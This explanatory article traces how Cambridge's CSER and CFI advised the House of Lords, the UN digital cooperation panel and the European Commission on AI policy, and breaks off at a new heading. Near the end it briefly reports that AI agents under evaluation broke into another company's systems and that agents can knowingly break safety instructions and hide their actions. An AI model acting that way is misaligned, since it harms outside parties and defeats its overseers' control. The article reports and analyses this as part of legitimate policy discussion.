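# AI policy submissions by Cambridge's CSER and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2017 to 2021

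## The two Cambridge centres and who wrote each submission

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at two University of Cambridge centres advised three public bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) works on the ethics and effects of AI. Their researchers first advised a select committee (the Lords committee) of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee began an inquiry into AI in June 2017 and reported in April 2018. The researchers next advised the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the UN panel), which worked from July 2018 to June 2019. They then advised the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, which proposed rules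 for AI in a White Paper of February 2020 and asked for comments.

The submissions had mixed authorship. Of eight submissions dating from 2017 to 2020, only two carried the names of both centres, and those two went to the House of Lords.

### CSER, CFI and the people they shared

Three people founded CSER in 2012: Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge; and Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who helped build Skype. Rees told the South China Morning Post that the main threats to human survival "now come from people, not from nature". At first the centre had no premises and no long-term money, as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) recalled the following year in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Price had approached FHI soon after the launch, and the two groups applied together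 for a European research grant, with Price, Rees, the economist Partha Dasgupta and FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, as joint leaders. Tallinn paid the start-up costs. CRASSH, an existing humanities centre at Cambridge, housed CSER, and the FHI researcher managed CSER part-time. CSER's ties to Oxford are therefore older than CFI, which makes it less surprising that CSER's co-authors on the UN paper came from Oxford.

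CFI grew out of CSER. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a new centre on the opportunities and challenges of machine intelligence. Price became its director. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped to develop the proposal. He said the new centre would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and set it in a broader context, with themes such as different kinds of intelligence and autonomous weapons. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CFI would be a stand-alone body but would collaborate extensively with CSER. From the start, CFI also had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*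 (2015) shows that the Oxford side involved FHI, which therefore had links to both Cambridge centres.

CSER studies AI as one of several dangers, alongside engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. CFI studies only AI but covers far more of it. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists CFI topics ranging from algorithmic transparency and discrimination to automated warfare, consciousness and the effects of AI on democracy.

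The centres also differed in their funding. CFI began with one very large grant, while CSER raised its budget from many donors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes later announced, in *Fundraising Success*, a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts, to support CSER from 2019 to 2024. Their list of benefactors includes the Future of Life Institute, which also ran a grants programme for AI safety, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Some of CSER's money thus came from organisations that already took seriously the extreme risks on which it gave policy advice.

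The same announcement made Catherine Rhodes CSER's executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as co-director and took charge of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme the two centres run jointly. Its researchers study how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, look for ways to steer those effects, and work with governments and companies to get policy recommendations adopted.

CSER and CFI were separate centres with overlapping staff when their researchers wrote to the Lords, the UN and the Commission. Both now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023 within the School of Arts and Humanities. The institute also includes the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Stephen Cave, formerly CFI's executive director, was the institute's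 director at its launch, and the historian Matthew Connelly had recently taken over CSER.

### How an open call for evidence works

In an open call, a body publishes questions and a deadline, anyone may reply, and the body decides how to use the replies. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) is a typical example. It appeared on 19 July 2017 and gave people seven weeks to answer eleven questions, on topics including the likely pace of technical change, the data monopolies of large companies and whether the government should regulate AI. Respondents could skip questions. The committee asked for practical examples and no more than six sides of A4. It also required each author to state whether they were writing as an individual or for an organisation, which probably explains why some of the Cambridge evidence appears under personal names and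 some under the names of the centres.

A submission became the committee's property once it arrived, and the members decided whether to accept it as evidence and whether to publish it. Accepted submissions went on the record, but the call did not require the committee to discuss or adopt their recommendations. The committee could only make recommendations to the government.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in person, according to its report *AI in the UK* (2018). None of the witnesses appeared on behalf of CSER or CFI. Bostrom represented FHI in the first session. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had joined CSER's advisory board by 2013, also appeared, but as president of the Royal Statistical Society. Committee members met CFI academics less formally when they visited Cambridge on 16 November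 2017.

The European Commission's consultation worked more like a survey. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) rated a list of concerns by importance and answered a set question on whether existing law was enough, then argued their case in free text. Officials had already framed the issues, so a response and European law may agree simply because both started from the same White Paper.

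In 2019, a reader on an online forum asked CSER, in effect, how much such papers can achieve. The question appeared beneath *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a proposal that Kemp, Cihon and colleagues had written for the UN panel. CSER's executive director replied that open calls are "noisy processes" that attract hundreds of submissions, and that they are a poor way to move policy on controversial or very concrete points. The submissions the director had worked on mostly summarised published research and made sensible recommendations that few people would dispute. Occasionally they tried to keep a less familiar idea within respectable discussion, such as the claim that many experts think human-level AI plausible at some uncertain date. The director preferred this to any claim that extinction from AI was imminent.

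The main benefit the director hoped for was reputation. Officials can more easily justify spending time with a centre that has featured favourably in a public inquiry than with an unknown one, and detailed conversations can follow. But the director could not separate the effect of the submissions from that of the Cambridge and Oxford names, the centres' academic record, or meetings that would have happened anyway. This is an informal comment from someone with a stake in the matter, but it seems fairly trustworthy because a director looking for credit would have had reason to claim more. It also suggests that the submissions' moderate tone, which suited the occasion, may not fully reflect how worried their writers were.

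### Who signed what

The Lords evidence has the most complicated authorship. The committee's witness list attributes AIC0150 to Shahar Avin, Simon Beard, Martina Kunz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Andrew Ware, without naming an institution. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes it as Beard's work, with input from the other four and from Haydn Belfield, whom the committee does not list. Kunz was at CFI and Ware at the University of New Hampshire, so the document drew on both centres and on one person outside Cambridge.

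Cave wrote most of CFI's own submission, with help from staff and collaborators of both centres. CSER's description of it gives no reference number, but it is most likely AIC0182, because the other two documents listed under CFI alone, AIC0236 and AIC0238, come near the end of a series that runs to AIC0248 and probably arrived later. If so, CSER staff helped write a document listed under CFI alone. AIC0237 and AIC0239 are listed under both centres. AIC0236 to AIC0239 appear to have been submitted together, since their numbers are consecutive. The witness list names no individual author for any of these four.

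Four of the UN paper's seven authors belonged to CSER and three to FHI, which then housed the Centre for the Governance of AI. None gave CFI as an affiliation. It is unclear whether CFI wrote to the panel separately; CSER's announcement mentions only the paper with Oxford. CFI's research did reach the panel indirectly, since the paper cites four works co-authored by Cave or Kunz.

In the European submission, the signatories described themselves as academic researchers with positions at the Universitat Politècnica de València, the University of Copenhagen, the University of Cambridge and CFI. They did not say who held which position or mention CSER in that description, although CSER published the response on its website as the work of "our researchers".

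| Submission | Date | Recipient | Named authors | Institutions | How far joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC0150 | 2017 | Lords committee | Beard, Avin, Kunz, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ware (CSER also credits Belfield) | CSER, CFI, University of New Hampshire | Individuals from both centres and one outsider |
| AIC0182 | 2017 | Lords committee | None in the witness list; probably Cave for the most part | CFI | CFI's name alone, probably with CSER input |
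| AIC0236, AIC0238 | 2017–18 | Lords committee | None in the witness list | CFI | CFI's name alone |
| AIC0237, AIC0239 | 2017–18 | Lords committee | None in the witness list | CSER and CFI | Both centres by name |
| Proposal for international AI governance | 2019 | UN panel | Kemp, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cremer (CSER); Cihon, Maas, Leung (FHI) | CSER and FHI | Joint with Oxford; no CFI author |
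| Response on the White Paper | 15 June 2020 | European Commission | Belfield, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Maas, Hagerty, Whittlestone | Valencia, Copenhagen, Cambridge, CFI | Individual researchers |

Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only person whose name is on a submission to all three bodies, though Belfield would be a second if CSER's account of AIC0150 is correct. Matthijs Maas signed the UN paper as a member of FHI and then the European response a year later. The continuity came more from a small circle of researchers who moved between institutions and kept writing together than from any standing arrangement between the two centres. In the forum discussion of the UN paper, CSER staff said that they tended to check with other leading groups when considering a submission, that this often led to a joint one, and that they thought the credit should be shared.

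### AI and AI policy in 2017

When the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called for evidence, excitement about AI centred on deep learning, in which layered networks of simple processing units learn patterns from large amounts of data. Such systems could recognise objects and faces about as well as people could. They ran voice assistants, predicted traffic, sorted email and caught card fraud. Software for reading X-rays was just coming into limited use, and swapping faces in video had begun to need little technical skill. Each system handled a narrow range of tasks. The committee saw "little to no progress" on a machine with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, and it used the term AI to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise. Britain had no general law on AI, and the most directly relevant rules covered personal data: the EU's General Data Protection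 Regulation, due to apply from May 2018, and a Data Protection Bill on its way through parliament. The government published its Industrial Strategy in November 2017, after the 6 September deadline for written evidence. By the time the committee reported, ministers were creating an AI Council, a Government Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

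## Evidence to the House of Lords, 2017 to 2018, and the return in 2021

The Cambridge researchers asked the committee to look beyond the narrow AI systems of 2017. In AIC0150, Simon Beard of CSER, with input from five other researchers, answered three questions from the call for evidence. In one answer, he raised the possibility, not mentioned in the call, that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

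### Benefits, catastrophe and the role of government

The committee had asked who was gaining most and least from AI, and how to reduce the gap. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, replied that members should care as much about how the benefits are distributed as about how large they are. Two policies may add the same amount to national income while one sends nearly all of it to a few companies, and a government that compares only the totals has no reason to prefer the other.

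The second part of Beard's evidence covered the catastrophic risks that future advances in AI could pose. It came under the committee's question about the ethical implications of AI and how to resolve the harmful ones, a sensible place for it because the subject fit nowhere else in the call.

In the third part, on government, Beard argued that intervention could increase the danger as well as reduce it. Three contributors to AIC0150, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz, gave committee members a likely example in person that November, when they warned of an international AI arms race or a new Cold War. A government that funds AI mainly to beat its rivals would add to the pressure for such a race, even if it also paid for safety research at home.

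Other witnesses saw less need for government to worry about who gains. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that "data-based monopolies" did not exist because data is non-rivalrous, meaning that a customer who gives personal data to one company can give the same data to another. That is true, but it shows only that a competitor could hold the same data, not that the competitor can get it. The committee also heard that start-ups needed a working service to attract customers, but needed customers' data to build the service. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch described how a company's data strengthened its market position, which in turn brought in more data.

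The committee agreed with the worried witnesses. It urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how big technology companies used data and whether they were monopolising it. It wanted the National Health Service to recoup the value of the patient data it shared with AI developers. The committee's position on distribution was close to Beard's, though many other witnesses had raised the same concern.

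### CFI on bias

The committee quoted CFI's evidence, AIC0182, on bias in existing AI systems. A machine-learning system finds patterns in its training data, so if past interviewers rejected good candidates because of their age or ethnicity, a system trained on those decisions will tend to do the same. Some witnesses thought developers could simply remove the bias from the data.

CFI thought developers also had to examine what the algorithms did with the data, because the algorithms might "exacerbate certain biases, or hide them, or even create them". For example, a system tuned for overall accuracy can serve a small minority badly, since mistakes about a few people hardly change the total score.

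The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence accepted part of this. It told developers to consider biases in the algorithms themselves, but it traced those biases to the beliefs and prejudices of the people who set the parameters. Its main remedies were therefore more diverse teams and ethical codes of conduct. These might help a company notice a problem, but they don't supply the technical methods that CFI said were difficult to develop. The committee also recommended public funding for tools to audit training datasets, with applications to open by spring 2019. That was useful, but it put most of the effort into the data, and CFI had warned against stopping there.

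CFI academics also wanted people from a wider range of disciplines to work on bias. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made the same case in person, and pointed out that philosophers, lawyers and social scientists had long studied prejudice.

### The Cambridge visit

On 16 November 2017, six members of the committee, including its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, went to Cambridge. They visited Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups, and CFI hosted the last part of the trip. After introductions by Stephen Cave and Huw Price, researchers gave four presentations.

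Zoubin Ghahramani, Adrian Weller and Tameem Adel wanted different transparency tools for different people. Developers need to find faults in a system, defendants in criminal trials need to understand and challenge evidence it has produced, and investigators need to work out what happened when a system failed. They added that it was often unclear what made an explanation good, and that this could depend on the audience. They also preferred to speak of trustworthy systems rather than of trust, because people should sometimes be sceptical. A well-designed system would alert the user when it reached the limits of its knowledge.

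The committee's eventual rule was stricter than anything in the note of this session. The committee said it was unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of deep neural networks. The CFI researchers had identified the difficulty with such a rule, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as satisfactory. The committee agreed that explanations should vary with the audience. But it cited IBM, Imperial College London and the law professor Chris Reed, among others, on the different needs of developers, users and investigators, so the resemblance to CFI's presentation is weak evidence that CFI influenced the committee.

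The second presentation was about stories. Sarah Dillon told members that she was more concerned about AI systems that were incompetent, or whose values did not match society's, than about malevolent machines. She added that society's values were often unclear. Kanta Dihal gave the example of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov invented the laws in 1942 for stories that are mostly about how they fail, but Dihal said that they had formed the basis of regulations used by the US Navy. Beth Singler described short films about AI that her team had released with surveys to provoke debate and collect data on public opinion.

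Dillon's argument was fairly close to the committee's view that films and sensational reporting had misled the public. Its emphasis differed from that of Beard, who had asked the committee to take catastrophe seriously, whereas Dillon wanted to move the discussion away from the most familiar picture of one. The two positions are compatible, because an incompetent or badly aligned system could do enormous damage without malice, but a politician could easily take Dillon's point as a reason to ignore Beard's.

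Marta Halina, Henry Shevlin and José Hernández-Orallo gave the final presentation, on the kinds of intelligence found in nature and what they might suggest for AI. They said that researchers understood intelligence poorly and had no good way to measure its various forms. They added that researchers also lacked benchmarks for judging the progress of projects such as AlphaGo, the program with which the London company DeepMind mastered the board game Go.

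The four later papers, AIC0236 to AIC0239, probably grew out of this visit, though this is a guess based on their numbers and labels. Their late numbers fit the date of the visit, and there were also four presentations. CSER staff gave the remaining presentation, on malicious use, which would explain why at least one paper has both centres' names on it.

### Malicious use and the one per cent

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz had begun their project on "bad actors" by asking how AI changed computer security. One answer was that it could increase the scale of attacks such as spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent email for a particular person, usually to steal information or install harmful software. Writing each email takes time, which limits the number of victims. An attacker who automates the writing can target far more people with the same care. FHI made this point in its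 own written evidence.

According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the Cambridge researchers thought AI researchers were often naive about how others might apply their work. They suggested that scientists should not publish around 1% of AI research, where an application carried a high risk of misuse and the risks outweighed the benefits. This went against common practice in AI, where even large companies often published their results openly.

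Committee members put the idea to two security specialists. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, agreed that researchers had a duty to avoid obvious misuse, but he preferred principles and guidelines to fixed rules. He compared AI with 3D printing, which can produce illegal firearms but has also brought major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed with him and pointed to "bug bounties", the rewards that software companies pay to people who report security flaws, so that the companies can fix them before they become public.

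The committee instead recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless applicants showed that they understood how others might misuse it and set out steps to prevent this. A check at the funding stage has the advantage of coming before anyone has done the dangerous work. Unlike the Cambridge proposal, however, it relies on researchers to predict what they will find, which they often cannot do, and it does not cover companies that pay for their own research.

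This is the easiest of the Cambridge ideas to trace. The committee named CFI as the source, put the suggestion to other witnesses and then recommended something milder on the same problem. It might have made that recommendation even without the visit, since FHI and several security companies had also raised misuse.

In February 2018, two months before the committee reported, 26 experts from universities, companies and other organisations published a fuller treatment, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage of FHI and Avin led the work, and Beard, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield were among the other authors. They looked at digital security, physical security and politics, and expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, to make new kinds of attack possible, and to make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. They were more cautious about publishing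 research than the researchers who had met the committee. They gave no percentage, and suggested that scientists assess the risks before publishing in areas of special concern. The committee cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the opening pages of its own report, beside an imagined scene in which someone receives a fake email in her partner's writing style.

### "Far more mundane"

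The committee published its conclusions on 16 April 2018, and Beard's warning about catastrophe had little effect on them. Members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines, whose abilities would far surpass those of humans, but that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Their chapter on risks covered legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, none of which concerns an advanced system escaping its developers' control.

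Witnesses including the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Professor John Naughton had argued that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from immediate threats to remote ones. This argument about priorities has some force for a committee that had ten months to cover subjects ranging from hospital records to school lessons, but it leaves open how serious the remote threats are. A distant danger can still justify early work, because some precautions take years to prepare.

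The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also had rather little evidence that the danger was distant. It cited one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, for its statement that there had been almost no progress on general AI. Wooldridge was well qualified to judge, but CFI researchers had told members that the field lacked good measures of intelligence, which should have lowered everyone's confidence about how far away general AI was. The choice between immediate and remote risks also fit CSER's work poorly, because its staff had used their time with the committee to talk about hackers.

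Some witnesses thought existing law was enough to regulate AI, others wanted immediate action, and a third group preferred to move in stages. The trade association TechUK said data protection law was sufficient for most of the concerns. The committee decided that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage", although the EU later chose binding rules. It said existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors, with enough money and powers to do so. It also proposed five ethical principles as the basis of a cross-sector AI code, which could later support legislation if necessary.

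The committee also asked the government to convene a global summit by the end of 2019 to establish international norms for designing, developing, regulating and deploying AI. It was more hopeful about international agreement than its hosts in Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Kunz had supported efforts to make AI development less competitive and more collaborative, but doubted that countries would agree to international restrictions.

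Autonomous weapons show why such doubts were reasonable. The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a much stricter test than other governments used. Under that definition, Britain could say it had no autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them, while building systems that another country might well call autonomous. Governments can hardly negotiate limits on these weapons without a shared definition. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to bring Britain's definition into line with other countries' within eight months.

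### After the report

The government published a formal response to the committee. In December 2020 the House of Lords published a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: no room for complacency*, on how far ministers had carried out the recommendations.

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years later than the committee had wanted a summit and on a different subject. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the most capable AI models, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That language is much closer to Beard's evidence than to the committee's report. But by 2023 AI had advanced a great deal and many prominent scientists had issued similar warnings, so the resemblance is weak evidence that a paper sent to the Lords in 2017 had any effect.

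On 29 January 2026, peers debated superintelligent AI, returning to the question that the committee had set aside. According to the House of Lords record, *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister who replied praised the government's AI Security Institute and accepted that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The minister said that the government was prepared to take further action but would not speculate about legislation.

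In June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the 2018 committee, opened a debate in the House of Lords (2026) and called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now". Eight years earlier he had backed the committee's report, which judged AI-specific regulation premature. The two positions are consistent, since the committee had said only that it was too early and had hoped that its principles might one day support a law.

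### The return to the Lords in 2021

Beard and Cave, who had led the two centres' evidence in 2017, appeared together in January 2021 before a different Lords committee, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. The committee was examining how well Britain prepared for extreme risks of every kind, and it questioned them about risks from technology.

The new inquiry suited CSER's interests much better than the one in 2017, when Beard had to fit catastrophe under a general question about ethics. The risk committee first asked witnesses what they understood by "extreme risk". Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by explaining how CSER defined and classified such risks. These risks included global catastrophic risks, which threaten severe harm across the world, as well as the existential risks in the centre's name.

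This time the five authors wrote explicitly on behalf of CSER, whereas AIC0150 was submitted under personal names. Only Avin had also worked on AIC0150. Two of the others, Matthijs Maas and Jess Whittlestone, had signed the response to the European Commission in June 2020.

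## The proposal to the UN panel on digital cooperation, 2019

Researchers from CSER and Oxford's FHI sent the UN panel *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, 2019), which CSER published on 26 February 2019. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked the panel how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technologies of every kind, from mobile banking to cyberweapons. The panel had 20 members, with the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba as co-chairs.

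The paper is short, and its subject is narrower than the panel's. Kemp and colleagues thought digital cooperation had to be based on effective international governance of AI, because its success would depend on how people used AI.

### Near-term and long-term challenges

The near-term challenges came from AI that already existed or that the authors expected within five years. They listed eight:

- human oversight of AI in military technology, decision support and infrastructure
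- bias and injustice in algorithms
- algorithms that people cannot inspect or understand
- cybercrime
- cyberwarfare
- the safety of self-driving vehicles
- privacy and surveillance
- automated propaganda

The long-term list had only three entries. The first was widespread job losses, which could deepen inequality and unsettle politics within and between countries. The second was military AI, which could upset the balance of forces or leave governments unsure who was stronger, making it more likely that one would miscalculate and start a conflict. The third was high-level machine intelligence, defined as an unaided AI system that performs as well as an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. If such a system's values did not match those of wider society, it could do catastrophic damage through accident or misuse. This definition set a much lower bar than the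 superintelligence that the Lords committee had set aside a year earlier, so the UN panel had to accept less to take the warning seriously.

Kemp and colleagues wanted governments to deal with both lists together because early decisions about AI shape later policy and technology, and the later effects could be far larger. For example, armed forces that get used to weak human oversight of simple systems will probably struggle to tighten it when the systems are more capable. This is a good argument for planning ahead, but a weaker one for putting every AI problem under one institution. Self-driving cars already fell under an international convention on road traffic, and Kemp and colleagues accepted that some specialisation was unavoidable, asking only that separate sets of rules not clash.

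Governments, companies and researchers had already published more than a dozen sets of principles, mostly agreeing on fairness, privacy, autonomy and the common good. Kemp and colleagues asked the panel to compile and sort these, and said that someone needed to examine where the principles conflict. For instance, a developer who wants to check a system for racial bias may need data on race that a strict privacy rule would make unavailable. They also borrowed the "polluter pays" principle from environmental law, under which whoever causes harm to outsiders pays for it. They did not explain how a court would trace a harm to one developer when several companies may have contributed to a system.

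### The proposed institutions

The proposal called for a dedicated and well-funded regime linked to the UN. This could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization, or a subsidiary body of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme.

Whatever its legal form, it would have four objectives. *Coordination* meant bringing together the AI work done under existing treaties and organisations. *Comprehensive coverage* meant filling gaps in international rules, for example on AI surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making. *Cooperation over competition* meant encouraging AI groups to work together on projects for the public good. *Collective benefit* meant responsible development and a fair distribution of the gains, which Beard had also urged on the Lords.

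Kemp and colleagues suggested three institutions that could form part of the regime. One was a coordinator of international AI law. The International Maritime Organization, the Council of Europe and others were already making rules that affected AI, but their members and functions differed. The coordinator would keep these efforts consistent and promote new treaties on neglected issues. The UN Environment Programme had done this for the environment, and helped bring about the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Alternatively, an umbrella body could bring new institutions together, as the WTO does for trade agreements.

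An Intergovernmental Panel on AI would measure and forecast progress, covering what AI systems could do across a range of mental and economic tasks, how organisations used algorithms to make decisions, and possible effects on employment. It would publish an assessment every three years, with faster reports on urgent issues. Kemp and colleagues welcomed the international panel that Canada and France had just announced, and hoped that, if it worked, it would grow into a truly intergovernmental body that also covered weapons.

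The most ambitious idea was a UN AI Research Organisation. Governments would pool money to build AI in the public interest, for example to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment. Its secondary purpose would be basic research on better AI techniques in the safest possible setting. The organisation was meant to draw talented researchers into cooperative work, but the proposal included no budget, and a public laboratory would have had to compete for those researchers with some of the richest companies in the world.

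Kemp and colleagues took their model for voting from the International Labour Organization (ILO), where representatives of employers and workers vote alongside governments. An AI regime could likewise give votes to important groups other than states. This is easier for the ILO, because employers and workers are fairly well-defined groups with their own national organisations. Kemp and colleagues did not say who would represent AI developers or the people affected by AI, or how many votes each would get. They also wanted the regime to review and update its AI principles every three years, to keep up with the technology and with countries' experience of it.

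### What the authors expected

In the forum discussion of this proposal, executive director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described open calls as "noisy processes". He said it was too early to show any effect from the UN paper, but he offered some evidence, including positive feedback, that CSER's submissions had been well received. The reader who had raised the question was pleasantly surprised by how strong the feedback was. Such praise shows that officials liked a paper, but not that they acted on it.

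The reader also asked whether other organisations were giving such panels the opposite advice. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not read most of the submissions, but he remembered some that dismissed or ridiculed existential risk from AI as conceptual nonsense. He said that when CSER mentioned human-level AI, it was usually to balance that view rather than to prompt action.

This is consistent with how Kemp and colleagues handled high-level machine intelligence, which they covered in a few lines at the end of a list. It is less consistent with their institutions' usual recommendations, which Ó hÉigeartaigh described as sensible and uncontroversial, because many governments would have objected to sharing votes with companies or campaigners.

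### The panel's report of June 2019

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation received 167 written submissions and delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. Most of the report concerns subjects other than AI, such as affordable internet access, online abuse and cybersecurity, but one recommendation dealt specifically with AI and other autonomous systems. The panel wanted developers to design these systems so that their decisions could be explained and humans remained accountable for their use. It called for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, and said that machines should not make life and death decisions. It also supported Guterres's call for a ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

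These positions overlap with the near-term list in the Cambridge and Oxford paper. But the panel described explainability and human accountability as an "emerging global consensus" and would very likely have endorsed them anyway.

On institutions, the panel did not propose a regime for AI. It set out three possible architectures for digital cooperation in general:

- **Internet Governance Forum Plus** would strengthen an existing UN forum open to governments, companies and civil society. New units would develop policy proposals, track trends and direct requests for help, but would make no binding decisions.
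- **The distributed co-governance architecture** would copy the self-organising networks that look after the internet's technical standards. People from government, business and civil society would write voluntary norms on a particular problem, and governments could turn them into law if they wished.
- **The digital commons architecture** took its inspiration from agreements on space, the climate and the sea. Different organisations would each lead work on a topic, such as AI in health care, and report to an annual meeting that gave guidance rather than rules.

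| Idea in the 2019 paper | Nearest equivalent in the panel's report |
|---|---|
| Coordinator of international AI law | A possible UN technology envoy, who might coordinate the digital work of UN bodies |
| Intergovernmental Panel on AI | No AI body; an "observatory" in the strengthened forum would follow digital trends in general |
| UN AI Research Organisation | No research body; an alliance would share digital public goods, talent and data |
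| Votes for groups other than states | Wide participation by such groups, but no ILO-style voting |
| Review of AI principles every three years | No fixed review in the recommendations |
| Preparation for high-level machine intelligence | No recommendation |

The panel's instructions partly explain the gaps. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures, which made it hard to recommend a new agency, however good the argument for one. Its members also disagreed about the three architectures and offered them only as options.

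The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation did recognise the problem that the proposed Intergovernmental Panel was meant to solve. It complained that policymakers lacked reliable data, and gave as an example estimates of the AI market in 2025 that ranged from $60 billion to $17 trillion. The title of the source it cited for the higher figure gives $169.4 billion, so the $17 trillion figure was probably about a hundred times too high.

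AI remained one subject among many in the follow-up. According to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, one of eight roundtables dealt with it before Guterres published his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. The Internet Governance Forum held its own consultation, mainly on the plan to strengthen the forum. The forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* asked how this would be funded, since its trust fund had historically been too small to cover even its basic budget.

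### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

The UN eventually created something close to the proposed Intergovernmental Panel. Member states committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, six and a half years after the Cambridge and Oxford paper. Its job is to assess how AI is changing people's lives and to give international discussions a shared basis in evidence. It has no power to make rules or inspect companies.

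The two designs differ most on membership. Kemp and colleagues wanted a body that was ultimately intergovernmental, whereas the scientific panel has 40 independent experts from all regions of the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, he wrote, but scientists need freedom from political influence if their findings are to be credible. Independent experts can probably publish faster and more bluntly than a body that needs governments to agree, but governments may also find their conclusions easier to ignore.

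The scientific panel works faster than the one proposed in 2019. It first met in March 2026, released a preliminary report on 1 July, and plans to report annually. A three-year cycle would now look slow. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) cites the preliminary report's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times between assessments made three years apart.

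The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and the management of AI. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. This dilemma is a good reason for the forecasting that Kemp and colleagues wanted. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio went further and said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

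In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which closely resembled the quick reports on urgent issues that the 2019 paper had suggested. It set out the findings from an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

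Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the preliminary report's definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train the systems, even though the experts themselves traced harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A definition doesn't settle who is liable, but the omission would be awkward for anyone hoping to apply the polluter pays principle, which depends on identifying the polluter.

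The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the scientific panel. The UN scheduled its first meeting for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and its second for New York in May 2027. The preliminary report was to give the first meeting a common starting point. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no voting system like the ILO's.

### The research organisation

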